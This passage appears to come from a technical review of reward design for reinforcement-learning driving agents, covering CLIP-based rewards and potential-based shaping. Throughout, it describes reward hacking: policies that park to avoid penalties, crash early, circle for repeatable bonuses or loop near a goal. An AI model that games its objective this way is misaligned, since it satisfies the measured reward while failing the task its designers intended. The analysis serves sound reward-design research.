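The rule for stuck cars ends the episode after 90 seconds below 1 km/h but adds no penalty, so the policy loses only later rewards. That loss can be tiny. If the policy acts ten times a second and training uses a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 90 seconds away counts for about 0.01% of its full value. A policy can also avoid the rule by rolling forward briefly every minute or so. With a maximum speed of 30 km/h, moving at just over 1 km/h when the target is zero lowers the speed term by about 3%.

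The full reward multiplies the product above by a weight and adds 1 point for completing the task. If the weight is 1, completing the task earns as much as one step of perfect parking.

The paper's pseudocode does not match these equations. One listing replaces the stretching step with 1 minus the limited score, which would put the target at 100% to 103% of the maximum speed in every scene. Another multiplies the maximum speed by the raw score, which would give a dangerous scene a negative target speed, so a parked car would always earn more there than one moving forward. The listings probably contain errors, because the trained policies slowed down behind other cars and sped up on clear roads, as the main-text equations predict. Anyone reusing the method should check the released code.

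### A proof that assumes accurate embeddings

*VLM-RL* includes a theorem stating that a policy trained to maximise the paired reward will seek scenes that fit the good description and avoid those that fit the bad one, and will therefore drive as desired. The theorem assumes that the embeddings accurately capture what the images and descriptions contain.

With that assumption, the result follows almost directly from the formula, since raising c means raising the first similarity relative to the second. Without it, nothing about driving follows from the theorem, and the assumption is in doubt, as two examples in the same paper illustrate. During a side collision, the similarity to the clear road barely fell, and only the similarity to the bad description showed the crash. When the car left the road, both similarities fell together and the combined score stayed nearly flat. Neither description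 mentions leaving the road, so even a perfect embedding might not have helped, and the lane-centre term has to penalise this mistake.

Under a second theorem, the raw score is robust because it can never change by more than the image's embedding does. But stretching the band multiplies any change in the score by 33, so the guarantee for the target speed is 33 times weaker. A shift of 0.03 in the embedding, which has length 1, could move the target speed from zero to the maximum.

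The quality of the embedding made a large difference. The team scored a side collision with four sizes of CLIP. The largest model's score dropped to −0.14 during the crash, while the smallest model's stayed around −0.02 throughout. With the same band, a score of −0.02 sets the target speed to a third of the maximum whether or not there is a crash. The policy trained with the smallest model did drive much more slowly than the one trained with the largest.

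The policy trained with the second-largest model averaged only about 2 km/h, so it had the lowest collision rate of the four. The formula would produce this behavior if that model scored most ordinary scenes near or below −0.03. An obvious precaution would be to set the band separately for each model, based on its scores on ordinary driving.

### Parked policies in CARLA

The main experiments used CARLA's Town 2, a small town with single-lane roads and 20 other vehicles. There were no pedestrians or cyclists, and the method did not take traffic lights into account. Each policy trained for a million steps, and the team repeated every training run with three random seeds. An episode continued with new routes until the car had covered 3,000 metres, unless it crashed, drifted out of its lane or got stuck. These are the averages at the end of training:

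| Reward | Speed (km/h) | Routes completed per episode | Distance per episode (m) | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions only | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.3% |
| LORD | 0.08 | 0.04 | 4.9 | 9.5% |
| Good description with a neutral baseline | 0.15 | 0.07 | 7.5 | 16% |
| LORD plus speed | 18.1 | 2.15 | 817 | 92% |
| Code written by a language model (Revolve) | 17.6 | 1.9 | 671 | 76% |
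| VLM-RL | 17.4 | 4.4 | 1,780 | 68% |

The policies in the first three rows barely moved the car. The collision-only reward was -1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, so a car that never moved got the highest possible return, zero. The third row uses Rocamonde and colleagues' method with descriptions such as "a car is driving safely". A still picture of a car on a clear road looks the same whether or not the car is moving, so this reward gave the policy little incentive to learn to move it.

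Collision rates need to be read alongside distance driven, because the last column alone would make these policies look the safest. VLM-RL's policies collided in 68% of episodes, but their episodes were long. Dividing the average distance by the collision rate gives about one crash every 2.6 kilometres, compared with one every 0.9 kilometres for LORD with a speed term. The paper's own figures are worse, at 2.5 and 5.4 collisions per kilometre, possibly because very short episodes count as much as long ones. All of these rates are far too high for a real car.

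The paper's abstract reports a 10.5% reduction in collisions and a 104.6% increase in completed routes over the best earlier methods. The collision figure matches the comparison with Revolve, and the route figure matches the comparison with LORD plus speed. Completed routes rose by about 130% compared with Revolve, and the collision rate fell by about a quarter compared with LORD plus speed.

### Why LORD drove on the motorway and parked in town

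Ye and colleagues trained LORD policies that drove well in Highway-env, but the same kind of reward produced an average speed of 0.08 km/h in CARLA. *VLM-RL* notes that Highway-env has simpler observations and controls. A more specific explanation is that the policy could not stop the car in Highway-env.

In Highway-env, even the policy rewarded only for surviving kept moving at about 20 metres per second, evidently close to the lowest speed its controls allowed. To survive at that speed, a policy has to avoid the cars around it.

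In CARLA, the policy controls the throttle and brake directly, so it can stop the car. A parked car earns LORD's reward for survival with much less risk of a crash than a moving one, until the stuck-vehicle rule ends the episode.

The fourth row of the table supports this explanation. LORD with a speed term used the same images, controls and collision description as plain LORD, but its policies averaged 18.1 km/h. Plain LORD therefore failed to move because it lacked an incentive, not because driving in CARLA was too difficult. Running LORD in Highway-env with stopping allowed would test the explanation directly, but neither team tried this.

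### Test results, and where the gain comes from

In the final tests, the best saved version of each policy drove ten fixed routes in the same town. VLM-RL's policies reached the destination on 93% of routes at an average of 19.3 km/h. Revolve succeeded on 83%, a hand-written reward called ChatScene on 73%, LORD plus speed on 67% and plain LORD on none.

The policy had a 93% success rate in testing, despite collisions in 68% of training episodes, because the test routes were much shorter. On empty roads, policies that completed all ten routes covered about 2,100 metres, or 210 metres per route. At the training rate of one crash every 2.6 kilometres, about 8% of such routes would end in a crash. The observed failure rate was close to that, at 7%, so the policy was about as likely to crash on each kilometre as it was in training.

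Removing one description at a time gave these test results:

| Version | Speed (km/h) | Success | Speed at collision (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good description only | 19.4 | 75% | 1.47 |
| Bad description only | 19.2 | 77% | 0.94 |
| Both descriptions | 19.3 | 93% | 0.02 |

The method in the second row is close to LORD with a target speed and lane terms added. It succeeded on 77% of routes, while plain LORD succeeded on none. Most of the improvement therefore comes from these vehicle terms, and the second description adds another 16 percentage points.

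The 16-point gain from scoring both descriptions together is uncertain. Three policies on ten routes make 30 drives, so the gain corresponds to about five drives. If two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 15% of the time. The training results also favor the pair, with 4.4 routes completed per episode compared with about three for each single description.

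A single similarity of 0.2 lies far outside the band of −0.03 to 0, so each single-description version needed different limits to produce a useful target speed. If the team chose those limits less carefully than the ones for the pair, some of the gap comes from the tuning rather than the missing description.

The policies transferred fairly well to other CARLA towns. Success was 100% in Town 1, 87% in Towns 3 and 5, and 70% in Town 4, which has long routes. With twice as much traffic in Town 2, success fell to 80% and the average speed to 16.1 km/h. A target speed based on perceived danger should make the car slow down in denser traffic.

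### Rewriting the descriptions as the scene changes

Two fixed sentences cover few of the situations a driver meets. *DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) uses a small vision–language model to write new ones. The system compares the embedding of each top-down view with recently stored ones. When the new embedding is far enough from all of them, the model writes a "present" description of the current hazard and an "ideal" description of the desired outcome. These replace the bad and good descriptions until the scene changes again.

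The total reward has four parts:

r = task reward + ρ₁ × (speed × centre × heading × stability) + ρ₂ × (½ sim(view, ideal) − ½ sim(view, present)) + λ × sim(predicted next view, ideal)

The last part uses a small network to predict the embedding of the next view from the current one and the chosen action, which gives the policy a little credit for an action before its result is visible. The weights decrease from ρ₁ to ρ₂ to λ, so the vehicle terms dominate.

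Wasif and colleagues describe the product of vehicle terms as a hard safety veto because it falls to zero when any one factor does. But the veto applies only to that part of the reward. A car that has drifted badly out of its lane can still earn reward from the two description terms, and only their lower weights limit how much.

Because the descriptions change, the same view can earn different rewards at different times. An accurate description of a hazard lowers the reward as soon as the model writes it, before the policy can respond. A danger that develops slowly may never trigger a new description, since each view closely resembles the one before. Wasif and colleagues list this last problem among the method's limitations.

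In Town 2, DriveMind succeeded on 97% of test routes, compared with 93% for VLM-RL. If both figures come from three policies driving ten routes each, the difference is one drive in 30. The results DriveMind reports for earlier methods are identical to those in the VLM-RL paper except for one standard deviation, so they almost certainly come from that paper and not from new training runs. DriveMind's policy also received different inputs, including a route preview of ten points spaced 5 metres apart, which alone could account for a difference of one drive.

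In the ablations, success fell to 67% without the description reward and to 87% without the prediction term. Without the vehicle terms, the policy averaged 0.58 km/h and completed no routes. The image-based rewards alone therefore did not get the car to drive, even with descriptions tailored to the scene and a prediction of the next view.

Wasif and colleagues also scored 10,000 real dashcam frames after converting them to top-down views. The reward was positive for 77% of them, compared with 88% of views in CARLA, and the averages were similar (0.118 and 0.130). Real images therefore do not shift the reward into an entirely different range, but someone would have to label the frames to establish whether the dangerous ones received the low scores.

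### Adding pedestrians and cyclists

In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang and colleagues tested the paired reward in harder conditions. They added 20 pedestrians, 20 bicycles and 20 motorcycles to the 20 cars in Town 2 and retrained all the earlier methods there. VLM-RL's success rate was 40%, compared with 93% in the original setting.

The pair of descriptions mentions only car accidents, so a pedestrian stepping into the road has no clear effect on either similarity. Huang and colleagues kept the pair for the top-down view and added a second score for the front camera. When the object detector finds a person, bicycle, motorcycle or animal, a larger vision–language model uses three recent frames to pick one of ten sentences, such as "a pedestrian is crossing the road ahead". The second score is half the camera frame's similarity to the clear-road description minus half its similarity to the chosen sentence.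 If the model picks the one sentence that describes a clear road ahead, the two similarities nearly cancel, and the score is near zero instead of clearly positive.

The sum of the two scores sets the target speed, as before, but over a wider band, for example from −0.1 to 0.2. A change of 0.03 now moves the target by a tenth of the maximum, so the target is ten times less sensitive to small errors in CLIP. The reward also includes a large penalty for collisions but still has none for getting stuck, and a parked car still earns the full speed term when the target is zero.

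The test results include the success rate and the average number of collisions per drive. A collision ends the drive, so what remains is the share of drives that ended some other way:

| Reward | Reached the destination | Collided | Neither | Speed at collision (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene | 40% | 60% | 0% | 6.1 |
| Revolve | 40% | 60% | 0% | 10.3 |
| LORD | 0% | 7% | 93% | 1.5 |
| VLM-RL | 40% | 10% | 50% | 10.1 |
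| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 20% | 23% | 1.8 |

A drive in the "neither" column ended because the car got stuck or drifted out of its lane. Half of VLM-RL's drives ended in one of these ways. These failures also happened on empty roads, where DriveVLM-RL's policies had no collisions but failed on 30% of routes, and VLM-RL's failed on 23%. A car that stops with no traffic to wait for has either misjudged the road or learned that stopping earns reward. Separate counts for stuck cars and lane departures would show how many of these failures come from the parking loophole.

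DriveVLM-RL again succeeded in about five more drives out of 30 than VLM-RL. Its policies collided more often than VLM-RL's but at much lower speeds, which suggests that they had begun to brake. This comparison is based on about six collisions for DriveVLM-RL and three for VLM-RL.

In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues tested whether the descriptions alone could teach a policy to avoid people. They removed all collision penalties and let episodes continue after the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcycle. VLM-RL's policies averaged 608 such collisions during training, and DriveVLM-RL's averaged 476. At the end of training, 34% of VLM-RL's recent episodes and 27% of DriveVLM-RL's included at least one. Sentences about pedestrians and cyclists therefore seem to help, though DriveVLM-RL's collision count varied widely between its three runs. But a policy that hits someone in more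 than a quarter of its episodes has not learned to avoid people, so the explicit penalty is still necessary.

When the large model evaluated every frame instead of only some, success fell from 57% to 30%. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to false alarms on clear roads, such as a warning that a vehicle might suddenly appear, and partly to rewards arriving too late to match the policy's current behaviour. They trained this version only once, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

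In another single run, they removed the vehicle terms and used only the two image scores. Success fell to 40%, which they attribute to "defensive stagnation", where the car collects reward for a clear view by staying almost still. The average speed of 14.0 km/h, compared with 14.5 km/h for the full method, does not fit that description well. The near-standstill in DriveMind's ablation, at 0.58 km/h, is much better evidence that using image scores alone leads the car to stay almost still.

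In the four other towns, success averaged 6% for DriveVLM-RL, 7% for VLM-RL and 14% for ChatScene. VLM-RL had succeeded at least 70% of the time in each of these towns with only cars on the road, so that earlier result was a poor guide to how the reward would work in mixed traffic. A better description of pedestrians did not fix the low success rates in unfamiliar streets. DriveVLM-RL's collisions were again the slowest, averaging about 5 km/h against 11 km/h for the other two.

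### Teaching CLIP from labelled scenes

DriveMind and DriveVLM-RL change the sentences but leave CLIP unchanged. In *CLIP-RLDrive*, Doroudian and Taghavifar (2024) changed the embeddings instead. They collected 500 images of a junction without traffic lights in Highway-env, labelled each with a one-sentence instruction, and retrained only the top layer of CLIP on these pairs.

The policy had to turn left within 30 seconds, and once per second it could slow down, keep its speed or speed up. At each step, CLIP picked whichever of the three instructions best fitted the image. If the policy chose the matching action, it received a bonus of 1.2 times the similarity between the image and the instruction. The basic reward was 1 for driving at an efficient speed, −5 for a collision and 2 for reaching the destination. Unlike a description of a clear road or a crash, an instruction describes what the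 driver should do next, so the labels already contain a person's driving judgement.

Doroudian and Taghavifar trained policies with two standard algorithms, DQN and PPO, and tested each on 100 drives:

| Training | Success, one other car | Success, six other cars |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 70% | 50% |
| DQN with CLIP bonus | 96% | 72% |
| PPO | 78% | 56% |
| PPO with CLIP bonus | 38% | 26% |

The same bonus greatly improved one policy but made the PPO policy much worse. With one other car, the PPO policy ran out of time in 54% of drives with the bonus and in none without it.

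The bonus does give the policy a reason to take longer. If the similarity is 0.3, each matching action earns 0.36, so six extra seconds of following CLIP's instructions earn slightly more than arriving does. But the PPO policy often did not follow CLIP's instructions, especially instructions to slow down, and its speed fluctuated throughout the drive. It seems to have learned poorly, which is not surprising after only 8,000 training steps. Repeated and longer runs could show whether the reward or the training caused the time-outs.

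The DQN result is the more encouraging one because it used 500 labelled images, far fewer than the 200,000 examples behind DriveReward. However, all 500 images came from one drawn junction, and the policy was tested at that same junction. For real streets, someone would have to label images covering enough junctions, weather and traffic for the retrained layer to recognise new situations.

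## How added reward terms change which policy is best

Doroudian and Taghavifar rewarded the policy for arriving and added a bonus for following CLIP's instructions. Designers add such terms because a policy rewarded only on arrival may drive for a very long time before it arrives by chance, and until then every drive scores the same. Reward shaping adds rewards along the way, such as a bonus for getting closer to the goal, and driving rewards commonly contain several of these terms. But because training increases the total reward, the added terms can end up outweighing the reward for completing the task.

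### Paying for the approach and not the retreat

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the classic case, in which a policy was trained to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the policy received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the side of each circle where it headed towards the goal and received no penalty on the other side.

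Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a row of positions in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for every move forward, a forward move gains 2 points and a backward move still loses 1. Going forward and back therefore gains 1 point, and repeating this for long enough earns more than reaching the goal.

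A reward computed from the camera picture can have the same flaw. Suppose a designer wants a car to close up on the vehicle ahead, and gives 1 point for every pixel by which the box around that vehicle widens, but subtracts nothing when it narrows. With the camera used earlier, a car 1.8 metres wide appears 90 pixels wide at 20 metres and 180 pixels wide at 10, so closing the gap from 20 metres to 10 earns 90 points. Dropping back to 20 metres loses no points, and closing in again earns another 90. A policy that keeps surging and dropping back all the way down the motorway therefore scores higher than one that closes up once and stays there.

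In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) give a general formula for such loops. If a reward adds points for increases in some score and ignores decreases, any loop back to the starting point earns half the sum of the sizes of all the changes, up and down. For the box, that is (90 + 90) / 2 = 90. They also tried a bonus of this kind in two small grid mazes, where the policy could see only nearby squares. Stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares forever was worth about 2 points after discounting, while reaching the goal earned at most 1. The policy failed to learn the task in all 20 training runs with this bonus.

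It is easy to write a driving reward that accidentally lets a car earn progress reward repeatedly on the same stretch of road. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines progress along the lane, speed, a penalty for straying from the lane centre, and a final bonus or penalty. It multiplies progress by an indicator of whether the car is driving in the correct direction. If the indicator is zero in the wrong direction, a car that turns round and drives back loses none of its progress reward and can earn it again by driving forward over the same stretch. Without the indicator, driving back would subtract the reward earned by driving forward.

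### Charging for the way back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add hints without changing which policies are best. The designer attaches a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. In the example above, the potential is the width of the box. When the car moves from state s to the next state s′, the added reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

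where γ is the discount factor used in training. Over a drive of three steps, the added rewards sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

After multiplying out the brackets, γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). These cancel, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). For a drive of T steps, the sum is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Only the potentials of the first and last states remain. The policy cannot affect the first state, and if the designer sets the potential of the last state to zero, the hints lower the return of every drive from the same start by the same amount, Φ(s₀). The ranking of policies, including which one is best, therefore does not change.

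In the loop behind the lead car, the policy now gains 90 points closing in and loses 90 dropping back, for a total of zero without discounting. With γ = 0.9 and one step for each leg, closing in earns 0.9 × 180 − 90 = 72. Dropping back earns 0.9 × 90 − 180 = −99, or −89.1 after discounting, so the loop earns −17.1. A car that holds its distance at 20 metres for the same two steps earns −9 and then −8.1, which is also −17.1, so the loop has no advantage over holding distance.

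Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward is safe in general. Another form may work in a particular environment, but the designer then has to know something about that environment. For example, the image-goal drone discussed earlier lost five times as much reward for each metre it moved away from its goal as it gained for each metre towards it, so it could not gain reward by flying in a loop. But if the simulator measures distance in a straight line, the same rule heavily penalises a detour around a wall, and the drone may earn more reward by staying on the wrong side.

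Many training methods keep an estimate of how much reward will follow each action. For these methods, Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based hints have the same effect as adding the potential to the initial estimates and then training on the original reward. The hints therefore leave the goal of training unchanged.

### Discounting and the last state

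The cancellation requires the γ in the formula to match the one used in training. If the designer leaves it out and adds the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the policy gains 90 points for closing in and loses 90 a step later, which discounting reduces to 81, so each loop earns 9 points. The plain difference is correct when training does not discount, but the theorem then requires every drive to end eventually.

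The potential of the last state matters even more. A lead car's box is widest just before a rear-end collision, at 600 pixels when the car is 3 metres from the camera. If a crash ends the drive and the last potential still counts, a policy that crashes keeps 600 × γᵀ points, whereas one following at 20 metres when the drive ends keeps only 90 × γᵀ. The hints would then favour crashing into the lead car.

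Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows how shaping can make the worse of two endings score higher. One ending earns 100 points and has a potential of 10, and the other earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. With γ = 0.9, the final step is worth 100 + 9 = 109 for the first ending and 900 for the second. Setting the potential to zero wherever a drive ends solves the problem, because the last step then cancels the shaping reward added so far.

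Grześ applies this rule to drives that end because time runs out, and so does *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025). Khabibullaev and Dandekar leave the potential unchanged at the time limit. This made little difference in their mazes, because the limit was 324 steps and discounting multiplies the final potential by 0.99³²⁴, or about 0.04. The choice would matter more on short drives. On a real car, the rule should also cover takeovers by the safety driver, since these also end the drive.

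### Turning to match the goal picture

Image-goal navigation provides an example of a flawed hint that researchers found and repaired. A robot should arrive not only at the place where someone took the goal picture but also facing the same way. Rewarding it for getting closer does not teach it which way to face. An earlier method called ZER therefore added a reward for turning in the right direction, which applied only within a set radius of the goal. If θ is the remaining angle in radians, the added reward at each step was

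previous θ − current θ inside the circle, and 0 outside it

Suppose the radius is 1 metre and a robot enters the circle facing exactly the wrong way. Turning round earns it π (about 3.14) points. It then drives out of the circle, turns back where turning carries no penalty, and re-enters facing the wrong way.

*OVRL-v2* (Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) trained policies with this reward in simulated buildings. The robot turned 30 degrees or moved 25 centimetres at a time, so the loop can take as few as 14 steps: six turns inside the circle, a move out, six turns outside and a move back in. Each step subtracts 0.01 points, and the reward for approaching the goal cancels over the loop, so each loop earns 3.14 − 0.14 = 3.00 points. Stopping at the goal while facing the right way earns a one-time bonus of 10 points. Four loops earn more, and a drive could last 1,000 steps, enough for 71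 loops.

Yadav and colleagues' policy learned to do this. After 300 million training steps, its training reward rose sharply while its success rate in unfamiliar buildings fell. A plot of one drive shows the robot going in and out of the circle near the goal instead of finishing.

Defining θ as π everywhere outside the circle fixed the problem. Turning round inside still earns 3.14 points, but leaving then raises θ from 0 to π and loses them all. Turning outside doesn't change θ, and neither does re-entering while facing the wrong way. The loop now loses 0.14 points, 0.01 for each of its 14 steps.

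With the repaired reward, the policy succeeded in 82.0% of test runs, compared with 76.5% with the original reward. Path efficiency, which gives successful runs less credit for longer detours, rose from 44.1% to 58.7%. Yadav and colleagues used the best policy saved during each training run, so the comparison understates how bad the exploit eventually became.

A smaller network without pretraining on images had succeeded about equally often with the original reward (60.6% of runs) and the repaired one (59.9%), although its paths were less efficient with the original. Yadav and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed the exploit because it only becomes apparent with enough training and a large enough model. If so, a reward that works for one policy may still fail for a more capable one.

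*Omni-IGN* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fix for a drone with four cameras. When the drone is within a metre of the goal, the error is the angle between its front view and the goal view. Farther away, the error is always π.

Neither version follows the 1999 formula exactly, because both use the plain difference without γ. With γ = 0.99, a robot that enters the circle facing the right way, leaves ten steps later and keeps alternating could earn about 1.6 points from the angle term over an endless drive. Entering once and finishing earns 3.14 points from the same term, plus the arrival bonus, so omitting γ does no harm here. Both versions also let the robot keep its 3.14 points at the end of the drive, which changes the ranking of policies in favour of those that finish close to the goal and facing the right way.

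### Safe hints can still slow training

The theorem concerns the best policies, which training may never find. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's mazes, the policy had to find the one gap in a wall or a line of lava. In the lava mazes, a potential based on the shortest walkable route sped up learning. A potential based on straight-line distance did no better than using no potential, and it more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training.

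The deaths happen because the potential is zero in the last state of an episode. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set the potential to minus the remaining distance, scaled to be −1 at the start, so it is −0.5 halfway to the goal. Stepping into the lava there ends the episode and raises the potential to zero, which earns 0.5 points at once, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode the added rewards total the same whether the policy dies or succeeds, but a policy at the start of training has not yet learned what it loses by dying. A car trained with the same potential would get the same kind of reward for crashing. This wastes training time in a simulator, and it is a good reason not to use such a potential on a real road.

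Positive potentials have a different weakness. Müller and Kudenko point out that a small improvement can earn a negative reward, because the discount factor slightly reduces the new potential. If the box around the lead car grows from 90 to 90.5 pixels and γ is 0.99, the hint is 0.99 × 90.5 − 90, or about −0.4. Holding the distance earns −0.9, so closing in is still better, but a policy that has tried only one of the two might learn to avoid it.

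Some of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's policies got stuck in loops even with a correct potential based on the shortest route. This happened in the wall maze when the policy could observe only a five-by-five patch of squares, and shifting the potential by a constant did not prevent it. A policy can therefore loop even when its reward terms do not reward looping.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that, on a humanoid robot, potential-based terms gave only a marginal gain in learning speed over ordinary shaping but were much less sensitive to their weights. This is useful for driving rewards, which often combine several terms with hand-tuned weights. Multiplying the one-sided box reward by ten raises the reward for each loop from 90 points to 900, while multiplying the potential by ten still gives the loop no advantage over holding the distance.

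### Image scores as hints

The theorem holds even if the potential is inaccurate, so unreliable image scores are a natural choice for the potential. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, gave a small vision-language model pairs of pictures from simulated robot-arm tasks and asked which was closer to the goal. They trained a network to predict the model's answers and used the network's score as the potential. They kept the original reward of 1 point for completing the task.

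An earlier method used such a score as the reward, so any mistake in the score could change what the policy was supposed to do. When the score is used as a potential, the same mistake can only slow learning. Müller and Kudenko found that labels from the small model still sped up learning, even though larger models give more accurate ones. They kept the potential below 0.9 so that the final step would always earn at least 0.1 points after subtracting the last potential.

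The CLIP scores from the driving experiments could also serve as potentials. Under *VLM-RL*'s reward, a parked car facing a view that CLIP wrongly scores as dangerous can earn the full reward at every step. If the designer instead used a safety score between 0 and 1 as the potential, and CLIP scored the view at 0.5, the parked car would get 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.005 per step with γ = 0.99. A view with an undeservedly high score would add reward once, when the car reached it, and the car would lose that gain later. However, the policy would no longer learn from CLIP what counts as good driving, so another part of the reward would have to penalize collisions and reward arrival.

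### The boat and the model vehicle

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a policy trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress. The policy learned to circle in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet the policy scored 20% more on average than human players.

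The targets were in effect hints that the boat could collect repeatedly. If a potential-based reward for progress along the course replaced them, circling would earn nothing overall, but the boat would still have no incentive to race. With no other reward in the game, every drive from the same start would earn the same total, whether the boat finished or drifted. Müller and Kudenko's 2025 paper makes the general point that potential-based hints cannot create an incentive to end at the goal, so that incentive has to come from the original reward.

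In *Computer Vision Navigation for an Autonomous Vehicle Model Using Reinforcement Learning*, Fernandes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to drive a simulated model vehicle along a track using a camera, but they computed the reward from the vehicle's position, not from the image. At first, the vehicle lost points at every step in proportion to its distance from the lane centre. It also lost 10 points if it left the track, which ended the episode. The policy learned to crash as quickly as possible, because a short episode accumulated fewer lane penalties.

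With the team's discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of p at every step forever adds up to 100p. Leaving the track immediately incurs a penalty of 10, so crashing is the better choice for any policy whose lane penalty averages more than 0.1 per step. A policy that has just started to learn may well drive far enough from the centre to incur a penalty that large.

The best policy under this reward was to drive to the centre of the lane and stop there, because the vehicle would then receive no further penalties. A larger crash penalty would have discouraged crashes, but parking would still have been the best policy. Fernandes and colleagues wanted to avoid both, so they added a reward for speed. The reward per step became the speed reward minus the distance from the lane centre.

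On a simplified track, the resulting policy drove five test episodes of 2,048 steps each without crashing. On the full track, which also had pedestrian crossings and parking spaces, training failed. The team attributes this to the extra lines in the camera image, not to the reward.

### When the underlying reward is wrong

The speed reward worked because it changed which policy was best, which a potential-based term could not have done. If the designers had instead used progress along the track as a potential, a parked vehicle and one that drove the whole track would have received the same total from the added term, and the parked vehicle would still have had the smaller lane penalty.

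The same applies to the collision-only reward that led policies to park the car in CARLA. Potential-based hints about the route might get the car moving early in training, but it should come closer to parking again as training increases the return.

Safe shaping therefore cannot correct a wrong image-space goal. If the underlying reward is for keeping the vehicle ahead at a fixed width in pixels, the best policy tailgates motorcycles, whatever potential the designer adds. At most, the potential may help the car learn to tailgate sooner. The reward for Yan and colleagues' drone has a similar gap, because it does not penalise collisions, and correcting the angle term did not change this. They added a separate safety layer, which estimates collision risk from depth and changes the policy's commands when the risk is too high.

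Correcting a wrong goal requires changing the ranking of policies, so the guarantee of Ng and colleagues no longer applies, and policies may be able to exploit the new reward too. Under Fernandes and colleagues' speed reward, for instance, a policy can score higher by cutting a corner at full speed than by staying in the centre at half speed, if the extra speed adds more reward than the distance from the centre takes away.

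## Checking a reward function before training

Comparing the returns of two imagined drives was enough to show that a policy could earn a higher return by cutting corners under Fernandes and colleagues' speed reward. A designer can make such comparisons as soon as the reward function is written down. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight such checks and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of the papers in detail, usually after asking their authors for missing information. The papers appeared between 2017 and 2020, so the results describe the rewards of that period.

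| Check | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same |
| Preference order | People agree that one drive is better, but the other has the higher return |
| Risk tolerance | Driving scores better than parking even at an unacceptable crash rate |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained policies share a bad habit that raises their return |
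| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters has no effect on the reward |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward until one training method gave good results |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits reward terms, ending rules, the discount factor or the step length |

A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a fault. Failing any of the other four is a reason to examine it more closely.

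### Shaping that nobody declared

Reward shaping adds terms for behaviour that usually helps, such as staying near the lane centre, to a reward for outcomes such as arriving without a collision. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers. Two more papers were debatable, and four had no shaping, including Kendall and colleagues' paper on the Twizy.

The shaping terms rewarded policies for overtaking, steering straight or keeping away from other vehicles, and penalised them for changing lanes. Each term makes sense most of the time, but the penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

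A penalty for using fuel could also discourage a car from accelerating out of danger, but Knox and colleagues distinguish it from a reward for steering straight because people care about fuel. If fuel is weighted correctly, any trade between fuel and safety raises the total value of the drive. Nobody values steering straight for its own sake, so a policy that gives up some safety to steer straighter only makes the drive worse. By this standard, most image-space goals are shaping too, because passengers don't value what they specify, such as the car ahead being 36 pixels wide.

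Of the ten papers that the team studied in detail, eight used reward shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the underlying reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe. Most also judged their policies by measures other than the return. If such a policy crashes often, a reader cannot tell whether it learned badly or learned exactly the behavior that was rewarded.

### Crash, park or arrive

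For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with one that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash the higher return. One of the seven came from a racing game, where a crash matters less.

These are the estimated returns for five of the nine, together with the return for arriving safely:

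| Reward function | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's original reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| A roundabout in CARLA | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Choosing speeds and lanes in CARLA | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Turning at a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

CARLA's original reward gave 1 point per metre of progress. A car that crashed after 500 metres earned 500 points and lost about 2, nearly all for leaving its lane. The crash penalty would have had to exceed 500 points to rank this crash below parking, and 5,000 points for a crash after 5 kilometres. A fixed penalty that passes the check on short routes can therefore fail it on long ones.

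The third reward function penalized the car for every second below its desired speed. Standing still for six minutes lost the car thousands of points, far more than crashing early.

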